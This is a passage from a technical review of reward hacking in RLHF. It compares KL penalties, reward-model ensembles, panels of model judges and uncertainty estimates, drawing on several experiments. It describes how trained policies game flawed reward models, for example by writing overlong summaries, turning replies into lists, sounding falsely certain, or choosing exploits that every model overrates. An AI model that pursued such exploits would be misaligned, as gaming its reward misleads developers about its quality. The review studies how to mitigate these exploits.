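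Sahoo and colleagues also propose that a large β makes the policy's responses less varied, and so makes it easier to push the policy toward responses that the reward models score wrongly. But their three policies had almost the same entropy after the first stage, and their own derivation contradicts the claim by showing that entropy rises with β when the reward is held constant. It is still unknown whether a large β in the first stage affects hacking in the second.

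### Who keeps the penalty

Whether developers use a KL penalty now depends largely on where the reward comes from. The penalty is still typical of RLHF, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but many developers omit it when a program can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues give two open models from 2025, GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3, as examples, and say the penalty was dropped to let the policy move farther from its starting point. They add that the developers of Kimi K2, another open model, kept it to stabilize training.

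Research papers have also moved toward dropping the KL penalty. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero for rewards from fixed rules, citing other recent work. Liu, Yu and colleagues also made zero their default because they had seen no gain from a penalty, even though their rewards came from judges that policies could fool.

Some problems that a penalty might address remain even when answers can be checked. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, with a rule-based reward and no penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth of the difficulty range but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth. With the gradient penalty, accuracy rose on both. The changes are small, and the experiment didn't test a KL penalty.

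Even without a KL penalty, a policy is still tied to its starting point, because training can reinforce only responses that the policy produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation and gave nothing for partial matches. A model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to do so after about 40 steps without progress, while one that started at about 0.5% never learned. A reward that gives partial credit can lead a policy to behaviour it almost never showed at first. A learned reward model also gives partial credit, since nearly every response gets a slightly different score, so it can guide a policy step by step towards an exploit. A program that only marks answers right or wrong gives much less of this guidance.

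Developers also have reasons to use a KL penalty other than preventing reward hacking. Clay and colleagues mention fluency, and Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment supports that benefit. The reason given for Kimi K2 is stability, which is a separate benefit because a run can become unstable even when the reward is accurate.

A KL penalty may also help prevent a model from losing earlier abilities, but there is less evidence for this use. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a separate training term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text from its original training data, to prevent losses on standard language benchmarks. The KL experiments described above measured reward, win rates or accuracy on the task being trained, so a penalty could have preserved other abilities without affecting their results.

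## Ensembles and KL penalties in the same experiment

In 2023, Coste and colleagues published what is still the most direct comparison of the two methods. They trained policies against single reward models and against ensembles, using several values of the KL penalty coefficient β.

### The 2023 comparison

The policy and the proxy reward models came from the open Pythia family. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on human preferences. After supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations, the policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one.

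The researchers made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped at random to imitate disagreement among human labelers. The reward models predicted between 60% and 75% of held-out preferences. Each ensemble had five members with different random seeds, and PPO ran for 3,000 steps.

These models are small by today's standards. The policy that Sahoo and colleagues trained in 2026 had ten times as many parameters.

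### Best-of-n

With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average for a single model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. Of the three rules, only the mean had overoptimized by n = 12,500, and only with noisy labels.

Best-of-n allows a clean comparison of reward models because, at a given n, the KL divergence is about the same whichever model is used to select the response. A higher gold reward at the same n therefore means a better reward-KL frontier. Gao and colleagues' KL penalty did not improve this frontier in PPO.

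Percentage gains in a reward model's score depend on where its scale puts zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. Coste and colleagues compared the final responses with those obtained from each single reward model, prompt by prompt, using the gold model's scores. With noisy labels and the variance rule at λ = 0.5, the ensemble won this often:

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-12,500 | PPO |
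|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61.3 ± 1.4% | 59.0 ± 3.7% |
| 44 million | 58.2 ± 1.0% | 63.0 ± 3.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.8 ± 0.8% | 63.1 ± 3.2% |

The 75% gain in gold reward corresponded to a win rate of only 58%. Most of the best-of-n advantage came from using several models, and very little came from pessimism. The ensemble mean won 57.8% of the time with 44-million-parameter models and 72.3% with the largest models.

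The rule for combining rewards mattered more in PPO. With the largest reward models, the mean won 56.2% of the time, about 7 points less than the variance rule. With the smallest, it won 50.8% of the time, no better than a single model.

### PPO with and without a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, both pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization and ended with more gold reward than the mean or a single model, but they did not remove it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 did, without any notable loss of reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took β = 0.2, twenty times as much, and the final gold reward was much lower. (The factor of 20 is approximate, since the researchers tested only selected values of β.)

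With a single reward model, the final gold reward was highest at β = 0.01, even though the policy still overoptimized. The stronger penalty that prevented overoptimization lowered the final reward by more than overoptimization did. With noisy labels, the mean did best at β = 0.1, ten times the best value for the pessimistic rules. At every β tested, the pessimistic rules matched or beat the average single model, and their lead was largest when β was small.

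The KL values on the PPO curves are hard to compare with those for best-of-n. Coste and colleagues estimated PPO's divergence as the average of half the squared log-ratio, which is accurate only when the log-ratios are small. If they applied this to whole responses, a log-ratio of 17.3 would give an estimate of 150, the KL value where they cut off most of their graphs.

### Disagreement during training

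The researchers also measured disagreement within the ensemble as the variance of its members' scores for the policy's responses. With noisy labels, this variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO maximized the mean, but rose only about 20% when PPO used the variance rule with λ = 0.1. With clean labels, the variance started much lower and nearly tripled when PPO maximized the mean. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 reduced the final variance slightly.

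The growth in disagreement under the mean is good evidence that the policy was moving towards responses that some members overrated. The small increase under the variance rule is weaker evidence that the policy avoided overrated responses, because that rule directly rewards low disagreement. A policy could also keep disagreement low by finding responses that all five members overrate equally.

Neither of the ensemble's settings needed much tuning. Gold reward hardly changed beyond four members, and most reasonable values of λ worked well.

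Those values are far below the theoretical default of λ = 1/(2β) that Hahami and colleagues derived. At β = 0.01 the default is 50, while Coste and colleagues used 0.5. If the members' scores for a response have a standard deviation of 0.3, the default deducts 4.5 and the setting that worked deducts 0.045. To get 0.5 from the same derivation, the adversary behind the formula would have to be penalized 100 times as much per nat for moving away from the ensemble's distribution over rewards as the policy is for moving away from the reference policy. Nobody in these experiments tried the default, so it might still work, but the gap is a reason to tune λ separately from β.

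### Why a small penalty and an ensemble work together

An ensemble can suppress exploits that its members disagree about, but not exploits that they all overrate by a similar amount. PPO can reach such responses if nothing limits how far the policy moves. A KL penalty is large when the policy raises a very rare response to a high probability, even if every member scores that response highly.

Both parts are visible in a small extension of the earlier example, in which B is the better answer and C is an exploit that one of five reward models scores at −3. Add a response D with a reference probability of one in a million and a true reward of −2, and suppose that all five models score it at 3. Taking the minimum suppresses C but not D:

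| β | P(B) | P(D) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | below 0.001 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.353 | below 0.001 | 0.352 |
| 0.25 | 0.696 | 0.047 | 0.602 |
| 0.2 | 0.565 | 0.341 | −0.118 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | −2.000 |

The best β was about 2.6 with a single reward model, giving a true reward of 0.119, and about 0.27 with the ensemble, giving 0.62. The ensemble suppresses the common exploit, so the KL penalty only has to be strong enough to suppress the rare one, on which the ensemble members agree. When β is much below 0.27, the rare exploit dominates.

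This would also explain why the pessimistic rules needed a small KL penalty in PPO but not in best-of-n, even at n = 12,500. Best-of-n already limits the distance from the original model, because it can't make any response more than n times as likely. PPO has no such limit over the whole run.

The two methods also differ in when they act. At the first step of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every log-ratio is zero and the KL penalty deducts nothing. Zhai and colleagues point out that the deduction can stay small or turn negative when the policy samples a poor response that it rarely gives. If the reward model overrates that response, training reinforces it. The penalty grows once the response becomes common, but an ensemble whose members disagree about it lowers the reward the first time it appears.

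Zhai and colleagues therefore penalize both KL divergence and the standard deviation of the ensemble members' rewards, with a separate coefficient for each. In their view, the KL penalty ties the policy to the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning, while the standard-deviation penalty ties it to the comparisons used to train the reward models.

### Doubts about the 2023 result

The gold model provided both the training labels and the final scores. If it scores some kind of response too highly, the proxies learn to do the same, and fine-tuning towards such responses raises the final scores without improving the responses.

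Sample answers in the paper's appendix illustrate what this can hide. On a prompt about the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single reward model repeatedly wrote that Seattle-Tacoma is a major hub, a clear case of overoptimization. The policies trained with the two pessimistic rules wrote more varied answers, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about a dozen miles south of the city, and the repetitive answer came closest, at 10 miles. One prompt is weak evidence, but an ensemble can't penalize a false number if none of its members can detect the error.

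Random label noise is also an easier problem than human error. Suppose that the gold model always prefers one response to another and a random quarter of the labels are wrong. The reward model learns that the first response wins 75% of the time. This shrinks the difference between the two scores to log 3, or about 1.1, but leaves their order unchanged. People's errors are often systematic, in which case every member of the ensemble learns the same bias. Eisenstein and colleagues, who did use human preference data, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

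Another worry is that a run of fixed length may end before its gold reward starts to fall. With the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy moved more slowly, and the ensembles' lead became clear only after the researchers doubled the run to 6,000 steps. When they extended runs with the 44-million-parameter models, noisy labels and β = 0.01 to 10,000 steps, the ensembles' gold reward stayed near its best level. The ensembles also kept their advantage at the same β with 35% of the labels flipped.

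The longer runs largely answer the objection for that setting. Coste and colleagues go too far, however, in concluding from them that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. The runs included a KL penalty, which can by itself keep the policy close to its starting point throughout a long run if β is large enough. Without the penalty, policies trained against the same ensembles overoptimized within 3,000 steps.

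A smaller weakness is that most PPO results for ensembles outside the main curves come from one seed, while the main curves average three. Another is that the researchers chose each method's β for the main comparison by its final gold reward, which a developer could not observe.

### Later comparisons

Ahmed and colleagues' 2024 test of a three-head reward model included standard PPO, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and 25% label noise. With a single reward model, gold reward rose and then fell. It was better maintained when the reward was the minimum of the three heads' scores.

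The paper presents these results only as curves and doesn't report β, so the experiment supports pessimism but doesn't show how much of the KL penalty pessimism can replace. The experiment also showed that how the members are trained matters, since the ensemble of complete reward models failed to prevent overoptimization when each model had made only one pass through the comparisons.

More recent papers mostly include KL penalties and ensembles as baselines for another method, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) does. The most informative for comparing the two is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), who trained policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

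One baseline had a single reward model and a KL penalty. For the two smaller policies, the researchers picked the best of six values of β between 0 and 0.2. The other baseline was a three-member ensemble with the variance rule, and its members were smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size similar. The win rates against reference responses at the end of training were:

| Task | Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Single model, KL penalty | Ensemble |
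|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0 ± 5.4% | 6.1 ± 3.6% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9 ± 3.1% | 59.6 ± 5.3% |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6 ± 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9 ± 2.3% | 81.8% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9 ± 5.1% | 38.3% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3 ± 4.0% | 46.9% |

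On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the KL penalty with all four policies, and with the smallest policy it ended below the starting point. Member size did not cause the gap, since three 1-billion-parameter members gave 5.9%, almost the same as three 410-million-parameter members. Gemma-3-27B, a judge from an unrelated family, also scored the ensemble lower than the KL penalty (3.5% against 13.3%), so the choice of gold model did not cause it either.

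On AlpacaFarm, the ensemble did better than the KL penalty only because the KL runs ended below their starting point. The ensemble ended almost exactly where it began, so it prevented a decline but brought no improvement. Its AlpacaFarm results also come from single runs.

These final scores partly reflect how far each run had collapsed. The KL-penalized Pythia 1B policy averaged 55.8% at its best point in training and 21.0% at the end, so stopping early would have mattered far more than the choice between the two baselines. Ono and colleagues don't report the ensemble's best score during training.

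They also don't state which β the ensemble runs used, so the contradiction with the 2023 result is hard to judge. A collapse at β = 0 would roughly match what Coste and colleagues found using pessimistic rules alone, while a collapse at β = 0.01 would be direct evidence against combining ensembles with a KL penalty.

The ensemble did better on AlpacaFarm than on summarization, possibly in part because the AlpacaFarm reward models had three rounds of comparisons per prompt and the summarization ones had only one. This resembles the finding by Ahmed and colleagues that one pass was too few. The explanation is only a guess, because the tasks differ in other ways and each new round contained newly sampled responses.

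The same paper gives some indirect support for combining a small KL penalty with a correction to the reward. Ono and colleagues' method measures how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change before a response's score moved from above its group's average to below it, or the reverse. Training gives less weight to responses that would switch easily, and counts the most fragile ones in the opposite direction. This is a little like using a large ensemble of reward models with slightly different last layers, without training any of them.

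With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, adding the reward-side correction raised the Pythia 1B policy's final win rate to 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for the penalty alone. At β = 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without the correction. The correction again needed a strong enough KL penalty to work, and with one it again did much better than the penalty alone.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) report a less favourable result for ensembles in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with five seeds per method and measured its highest gain in gold reward over the initial policy. PPO with a single reward model reached 1.20 and GRPO reached 1.27. Five-member ensembles reached 0.94 with the mean and 1.00 with the variance rule.

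The ensembles' shortfall is more likely due to the quality of their members than to excessive caution. The single proxy had 184 million parameters and had already learned from preference data before the researchers fine-tuned it, whereas both ensembles consisted of the same five small language encoders of different types, which had not. Wang and colleagues argue that guarding against the worst possible reward makes training too cautious, but this can't explain the shortfall, because the mean isn't cautious at all and did worst, slightly behind the pessimistic rule.

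All the methods performed similarly when the proxy agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of comparisons, up from 85.7% in the main experiment, because there was little error left to exploit. Every run in the paper used β = 0, so it tested ensembles only without a KL penalty, where Coste and colleagues had already found them insufficient.

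## Errors that all reward models share

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences, were more cautious about ensembles than Coste and colleagues. Every member of their ensembles gave high scores to certain kinds of reward hacking, so the ensembles did nothing to stop them.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving measured part of the problem in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from the first model, so they knew how far each ensemble prediction was from the right probability.

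The rank correlation between disagreement among the members and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members. With 42 members it reached 0.36, the best result in the paper, but disagreement still explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Giving each member its own sample of the comparisons made no significant difference.

Gleave and Irving attributed the lack of variety among ensemble members to the pretrained language model they all started from. Starting from a pretrained model lets a reward model learn from relatively few comparisons, but members that stay close to the same one hardly differ. Gleave and Irving guessed that an ensemble of thousands might be varied enough, and suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead.

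### Alike on familiar data, different on new responses

Eisenstein and colleagues tried the second suggestion. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which let them separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. They used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles accurately. For the first two tasks, they trained the reward models on human comparisons. For the news task, they trained them on examples labelled for whether one text follows from another, and scored a summary by whether it followed from the article.

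The 25 reward models for a task had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, correctly predicted an average of 71.4% of people's choices between Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The reward models' scores diverged once one of the models began selecting responses. In best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, the average reward rose from 0.67 to 2.88 according to the 3-billion-parameter model that made the selection. Models with the same pretraining scored the selected summaries at 2.63, and separately pretrained models scored them at 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappears when a separately pretrained model scores the summaries, but only about a ninth when the scoring model has the same pretraining. The gap was no smaller than with 220-million-parameter models.

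Given 16 Reddit summaries, two of the largest reward models gave the same summary the highest score 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they did not. During PPO, the models' rankings of the policy's responses became less similar, especially when the KL coefficient β was small. The rankings differed most between separately pretrained models.

### What separate pretraining gained

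To judge the results, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a larger T5 reward model on the same data. The table gives the share of prompts on which this evaluator preferred the selected response to one from the supervised model, using reward models with 3 billion parameters:

| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
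| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

On summarization, an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models with the worse rule for combining scores beat an ensemble without separate pretraining that used the better rule. Variety among the members therefore mattered more than the choice of rule.

The minimum's weak performance is hard to explain if ensembles work through pessimism. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that conservative rules did better with small reward models because high variance is a bigger problem there. Another likely reason is that the minimum is noisier than the mean. If five members have independent, normally distributed errors, the minimum has more than twice the noise variance of the mean, because it depends on a single score. The extra noise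 is worth accepting only when one member recognizes an exploit that the others overrate, which may seldom happen among 64 ordinary samples.

For PPO, the team ran training separately for each β, for 20,000 steps, until it had roughly converged. (Coste and colleagues instead read most of their curves off single runs, where a policy partway through may not yet have the best reward available at its KL divergence.) Pretrain ensembles gave a better reward-KL frontier than finetune ensembles or single models. The difference is easiest to see with the smallest reward models, which had the most errors to exploit. The evaluator's average scores for assistant replies were:

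| β | Single model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At β = 0.1 the choice of reward model hardly matters, because the policy stays in a region where all of them are fairly reliable. Pretrain ensembles, whose members are pretrained separately, can be used with a weaker penalty and reach a higher best score, but even they overoptimize at β = 0.025. With larger reward models, the evaluator's score for pretrain ensembles never fell as the penalty weakened.

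The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members, however, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google language model, to compare responses from the policies trained with the largest reward models. Ensembles again did better than single models, but win rates fell as KL divergence grew, which indicated more reward hacking than the first evaluator had detected.

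### Hacks that passed through the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the writing of policies trained on a pretrain ensemble with that of policies trained on its individual members, using reward models with 770 million parameters. They found five changes in the policies' writing that the ensemble did not prevent.

In the human comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were formatted as lists. After training, about half of the assistant's replies were, both with the ensemble as the reward model and with three of its five members. When summarizing Reddit posts, the policy trained with the ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied passages twice as long from the posts. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data.

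Training for factual accuracy quickly made news summaries shorter and reduced how many numbers they contained, since a summary with fewer details is less likely to contradict the article. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these summaries, and both kinds of ensemble brought only small gains on the task.

These measurements show how far the policies moved from the training data, not how much worse their responses became. Some readers may well like lists. But nothing in the comparisons supported such a large change, and the ensemble failed to prevent it because its members did not disagree about it enough.

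### Why the members agree when they are wrong

The comparisons contain short summaries and slightly longer ones, but hardly any that are twice the usual length. A reward model has to extrapolate to score summaries that long, and models that learned the same rule from the same data extrapolate in the same direction.

Suppose five reward models have learned to add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points, respectively, for each extra sentence in a summary. Ten extra sentences then add between 9 and 11 points. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grows from 0.2 points for one extra sentence to 2 points for ten, but the lowest score still rises by 0.9 with each sentence. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean doesn't stop the growth either, because both increase in proportion to the number of extra sentences. Subtracting half the variance from the mean does stop it, but only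 after 200 extra sentences.

The same point holds for errors in general. Let each member's error have variance $s^2$ across responses, and let any two members' errors have correlation $\phi$. With $K$ members,

$$\text{error variance of the mean}=s^2\left(\phi+\frac{1-\phi}{K}\right),\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=s^2(1-\phi)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one response (dividing by $K-1$). If $\phi$ is 0.8, averaging five members still leaves 84% of a single member's error variance, and averaging a thousand leaves 80%. The disagreement reflects only the other 20%. Optimization makes matters worse than these averages imply, because a pessimistic rule removes the reward for exploits on which members differ and leaves the policy free to pursue the shared ones.

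According to earlier research cited by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Fine-tuning pushes the policy far from that data, so Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly represent a response's distance from the human comparisons.

### Which shared errors a KL penalty catches

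Whether a KL penalty can stop an exploit that every member overrates depends on how rare the exploit is under the reference policy.

For the list format, the penalty was far too weak. Suppose that the reference policy, like the training data, used lists 8% of the time. Raising that to 50% while keeping everything else in proportion costs

$$0.5\log\frac{0.50}{0.08}+0.5\log\frac{0.50}{0.92}\approx 0.61\text{ nats}$$

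The assistant was trained at β = 0.05. By the formula for the best policy, half of its replies would become lists if the reward models scored lists only 0.12 points higher than other replies. The penalty for this change is about 0.03 points of reward.

The KL penalty for added length is similarly small. If the reference policy would stop at the end of a given sentence half the time, a policy that always continues adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.01, the value in the Reddit experiment, the penalty is 0.007 points for each such sentence.

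The KL penalty works much better against responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Always giving exploit D, the one-in-a-million response in the earlier example, would incur a penalty over twenty times as large as the switch to lists. Even together, a KL penalty and an ensemble therefore leave the policy able to exploit an error that every member shares, through responses the reference policy already gives fairly often.

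Raising β can limit the effect of shared errors. With β = 0.5, a reward advantage of 0.12 points would raise the share of lists only from 8% to 10%. But the penalty would restrict useful changes of style just as strongly. In the Reddit experiment with the largest pretrain ensemble and the mean rule, raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered the evaluator's score from 2.37 to −0.74. Gleave and Irving had the same worry about KL penalties, especially for tasks unlike those in pretraining, and hoped that uncertainty estimates would help avoid the problem.

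Staying near the reference policy, which the KL penalty encourages, doesn't guarantee staying near the data the reward models learned from. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the responses people compared usually don't come from the reference policy. In their assistant task, a different 52-billion-parameter model had written them.

### Reward models from different families

The five separately pretrained T5 models had the same architecture and were trained on the same collection of web text, so they were still similar. Reward models built on language models with different architectures and training data should differ more.

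Reward models inherit some biases from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and success, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and friendship. The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, and even then a gap remained between each of them and Alibaba's Qwen.

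This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, since the pretrained model fills in what the comparisons leave undetermined. It also exposes a weakness in combining ensembles with a KL penalty. If developers build the reward models and the policy from the same pretrained model, the reference policy shares the ensemble's biases, and the KL penalty pulls the policy towards them. Christian and colleagues make the related point that regularization leaves the reward model's inherited bias in place.

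But changing the model family removes only some shared errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models built on Llama, Qwen and the older DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they wrote a short correct solution, a long correct solution and a wrong solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The DeBERTa model gave long solutions higher scores, while several newer models penalized them so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. The members of an ensemble that included both kinds of model would disagree about length, so pessimism could help somewhat.

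All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of doubt. Adding the admission to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Any combination of these models would therefore reward a policy for sounding certain.

Fein and colleagues corrected this error directly. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, subtracted the average over unhedged ones, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This reduced the bias in all five models without a significant loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. The method doesn't require the models to disagree about the error, but somebody has to know about it beforehand. It worked less well for sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and for a preference for particular models' writing styles,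 which don't correspond to a single direction.

Averaging reward models can make an error they share more consistent. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies preference data in which a planted feature, such as the word "AI", tends to accompany better responses. An ordinary reward model trained on such data scored a response with the word above a similar one without it 76.9% of the time. A reward model made by averaging the weights of several others did so 96.8% of the time. A plausible explanation is that averaging removed each model's individual noise, which had sometimes hidden the shared bias.

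### Panels of model judges

Language models increasingly supply the reward by grading responses, and developers can easily assemble a panel of judges from several companies. Much recent evidence suggests that these judges are less independent than they look.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across different developers and architectures. Models used as judges tended to overrate weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when the judge makes the same mistake. A policy trained on that judge would earn reward for the mistake.

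The formula for the error variance of the mean gives a way to count how many independent judges a panel is worth:

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\phi}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the answers of nine models from seven families with the majority answer of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from nine independent judges of the same quality. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On a set of response pairs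 like those used to test reward models, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous items, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. But in about half of the unanimous errors, the voters wrongly labeled an item a contradiction, though only 16.5% of the items were contradictions. This looks like a shared bias.

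Stronger judges don't obviously fix this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among all the frontier models tested, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

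Wrong labels in the benchmark could produce much of this pattern. If 4% of the labels are wrong and two excellent judges each err independently on 4% of the pairs, both judges will appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46 even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Under the same assumption, the correlation between an excellent judge and one that is right two-thirds of the time would be about 0.09. Hossain and colleagues found 0.07 between frontier judges and weaker open-weight ones, but they say that their experiment does not identify the cause. The correlations among weaker judges are better evidence of shared errors, because a few wrong labels matter little when judges make many errors. Ten of these weaker judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

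Mixing strong and weak judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel of eleven was right less often (91.5%) than the three frontier judges alone (93.3%). A judge can count as independent simply because it makes many mistakes that the others don't.

### Training on two judges

Most of these studies tested judges on fixed data, but in *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on judges' scores and measured the result on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Training on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scores alone gave 0.296, and training on DeepSeek-V3.1's alone gave 0.338. Training on the average of the two judges' scores gave 0.307, which was worse than using DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

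The researchers then tried ignoring responses on which the judges' scores differed by more than a threshold. Each of these responses received the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so training neither reinforced nor discouraged it. This affected about 5% of responses and raised the policy's score to 0.347. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini as judges, and more weight on the more certain score, the result was 0.364. The best policy trained on a single judge reached 0.339.

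The evidence for this gain is limited. Liu, Harrington and colleagues chose the threshold on a sample of the benchmark, where three of the four thresholds they tried did worse than no filtering. On a second benchmark, of science questions, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant. They also acknowledge that ignoring disputed responses can be less safe than taking the minimum score. If one judge correctly spots a dangerous answer and the other misses it, taking the minimum would lower the reward, but their method discards the low score.

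Neither approach helps with the preference for long responses, an error these judges largely shared. Before training, 4% of the policy's responses reached 4,000 characters. After training on a single judge, the share was 16% with Gemini, 43% with GPT-4o mini, 76% with DeepSeek and 97% with gpt-oss-120b, even though the training objective included a KL penalty. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a direct penalty on length cut the average response from 3,869 characters to 1,815, while the HealthBench score on a sample of prompts rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

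## Uncertainty that grows with distance from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members can score an unusual response similarly because they extrapolate alike, and they recommended methods that represent how far a response is from the human comparisons. Researchers have since tried several such methods, which correct the reward as an ensemble does but base the correction on how unusual a response is, as a KL penalty does. "Unusual" here usually means unlike the reward model's training data, which may not resemble the reference policy's outputs.

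### Uncertainty from the last layer

A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the response's features, the numbers that the backbone produces. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the uncertainty of the score from these features alone. With $f$ as the features of a response and $f_i$ as those of the training responses, the uncertainty is

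$$U=b\,\sqrt{f^\top M^{-1}f},\qquad M=\tau I+\sum_i f_i f_i^\top$$

The sum runs over every response in the comparisons, preferred or rejected. The small constant τ only makes $M$ invertible. Apart from τ, $M$ is the uncentered covariance of the training features times the number of responses. The constant $b$ sets the degree of caution.

The formula comes from a bound on the error in the weights. If $\hat w$ are the learned weights and $w$ the right ones, the error in the score is $(\hat w-w)^\top f$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

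$$\big|(\hat w-w)^\top f\big|\le\sqrt{(\hat w-w)^\top M(\hat w-w)}\;\sqrt{f^\top M^{-1}f}$$

With high probability, the first factor is at most $b$. The full theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and adds a constant for errors in the features. Zhang, Ton and colleagues drop the constant because it is the same for every response.

Suppose that a reward model has only two features, how fully a response answers the question and how many citations it contains. The comparisons vary a lot in the first and hardly at all in the second, so that

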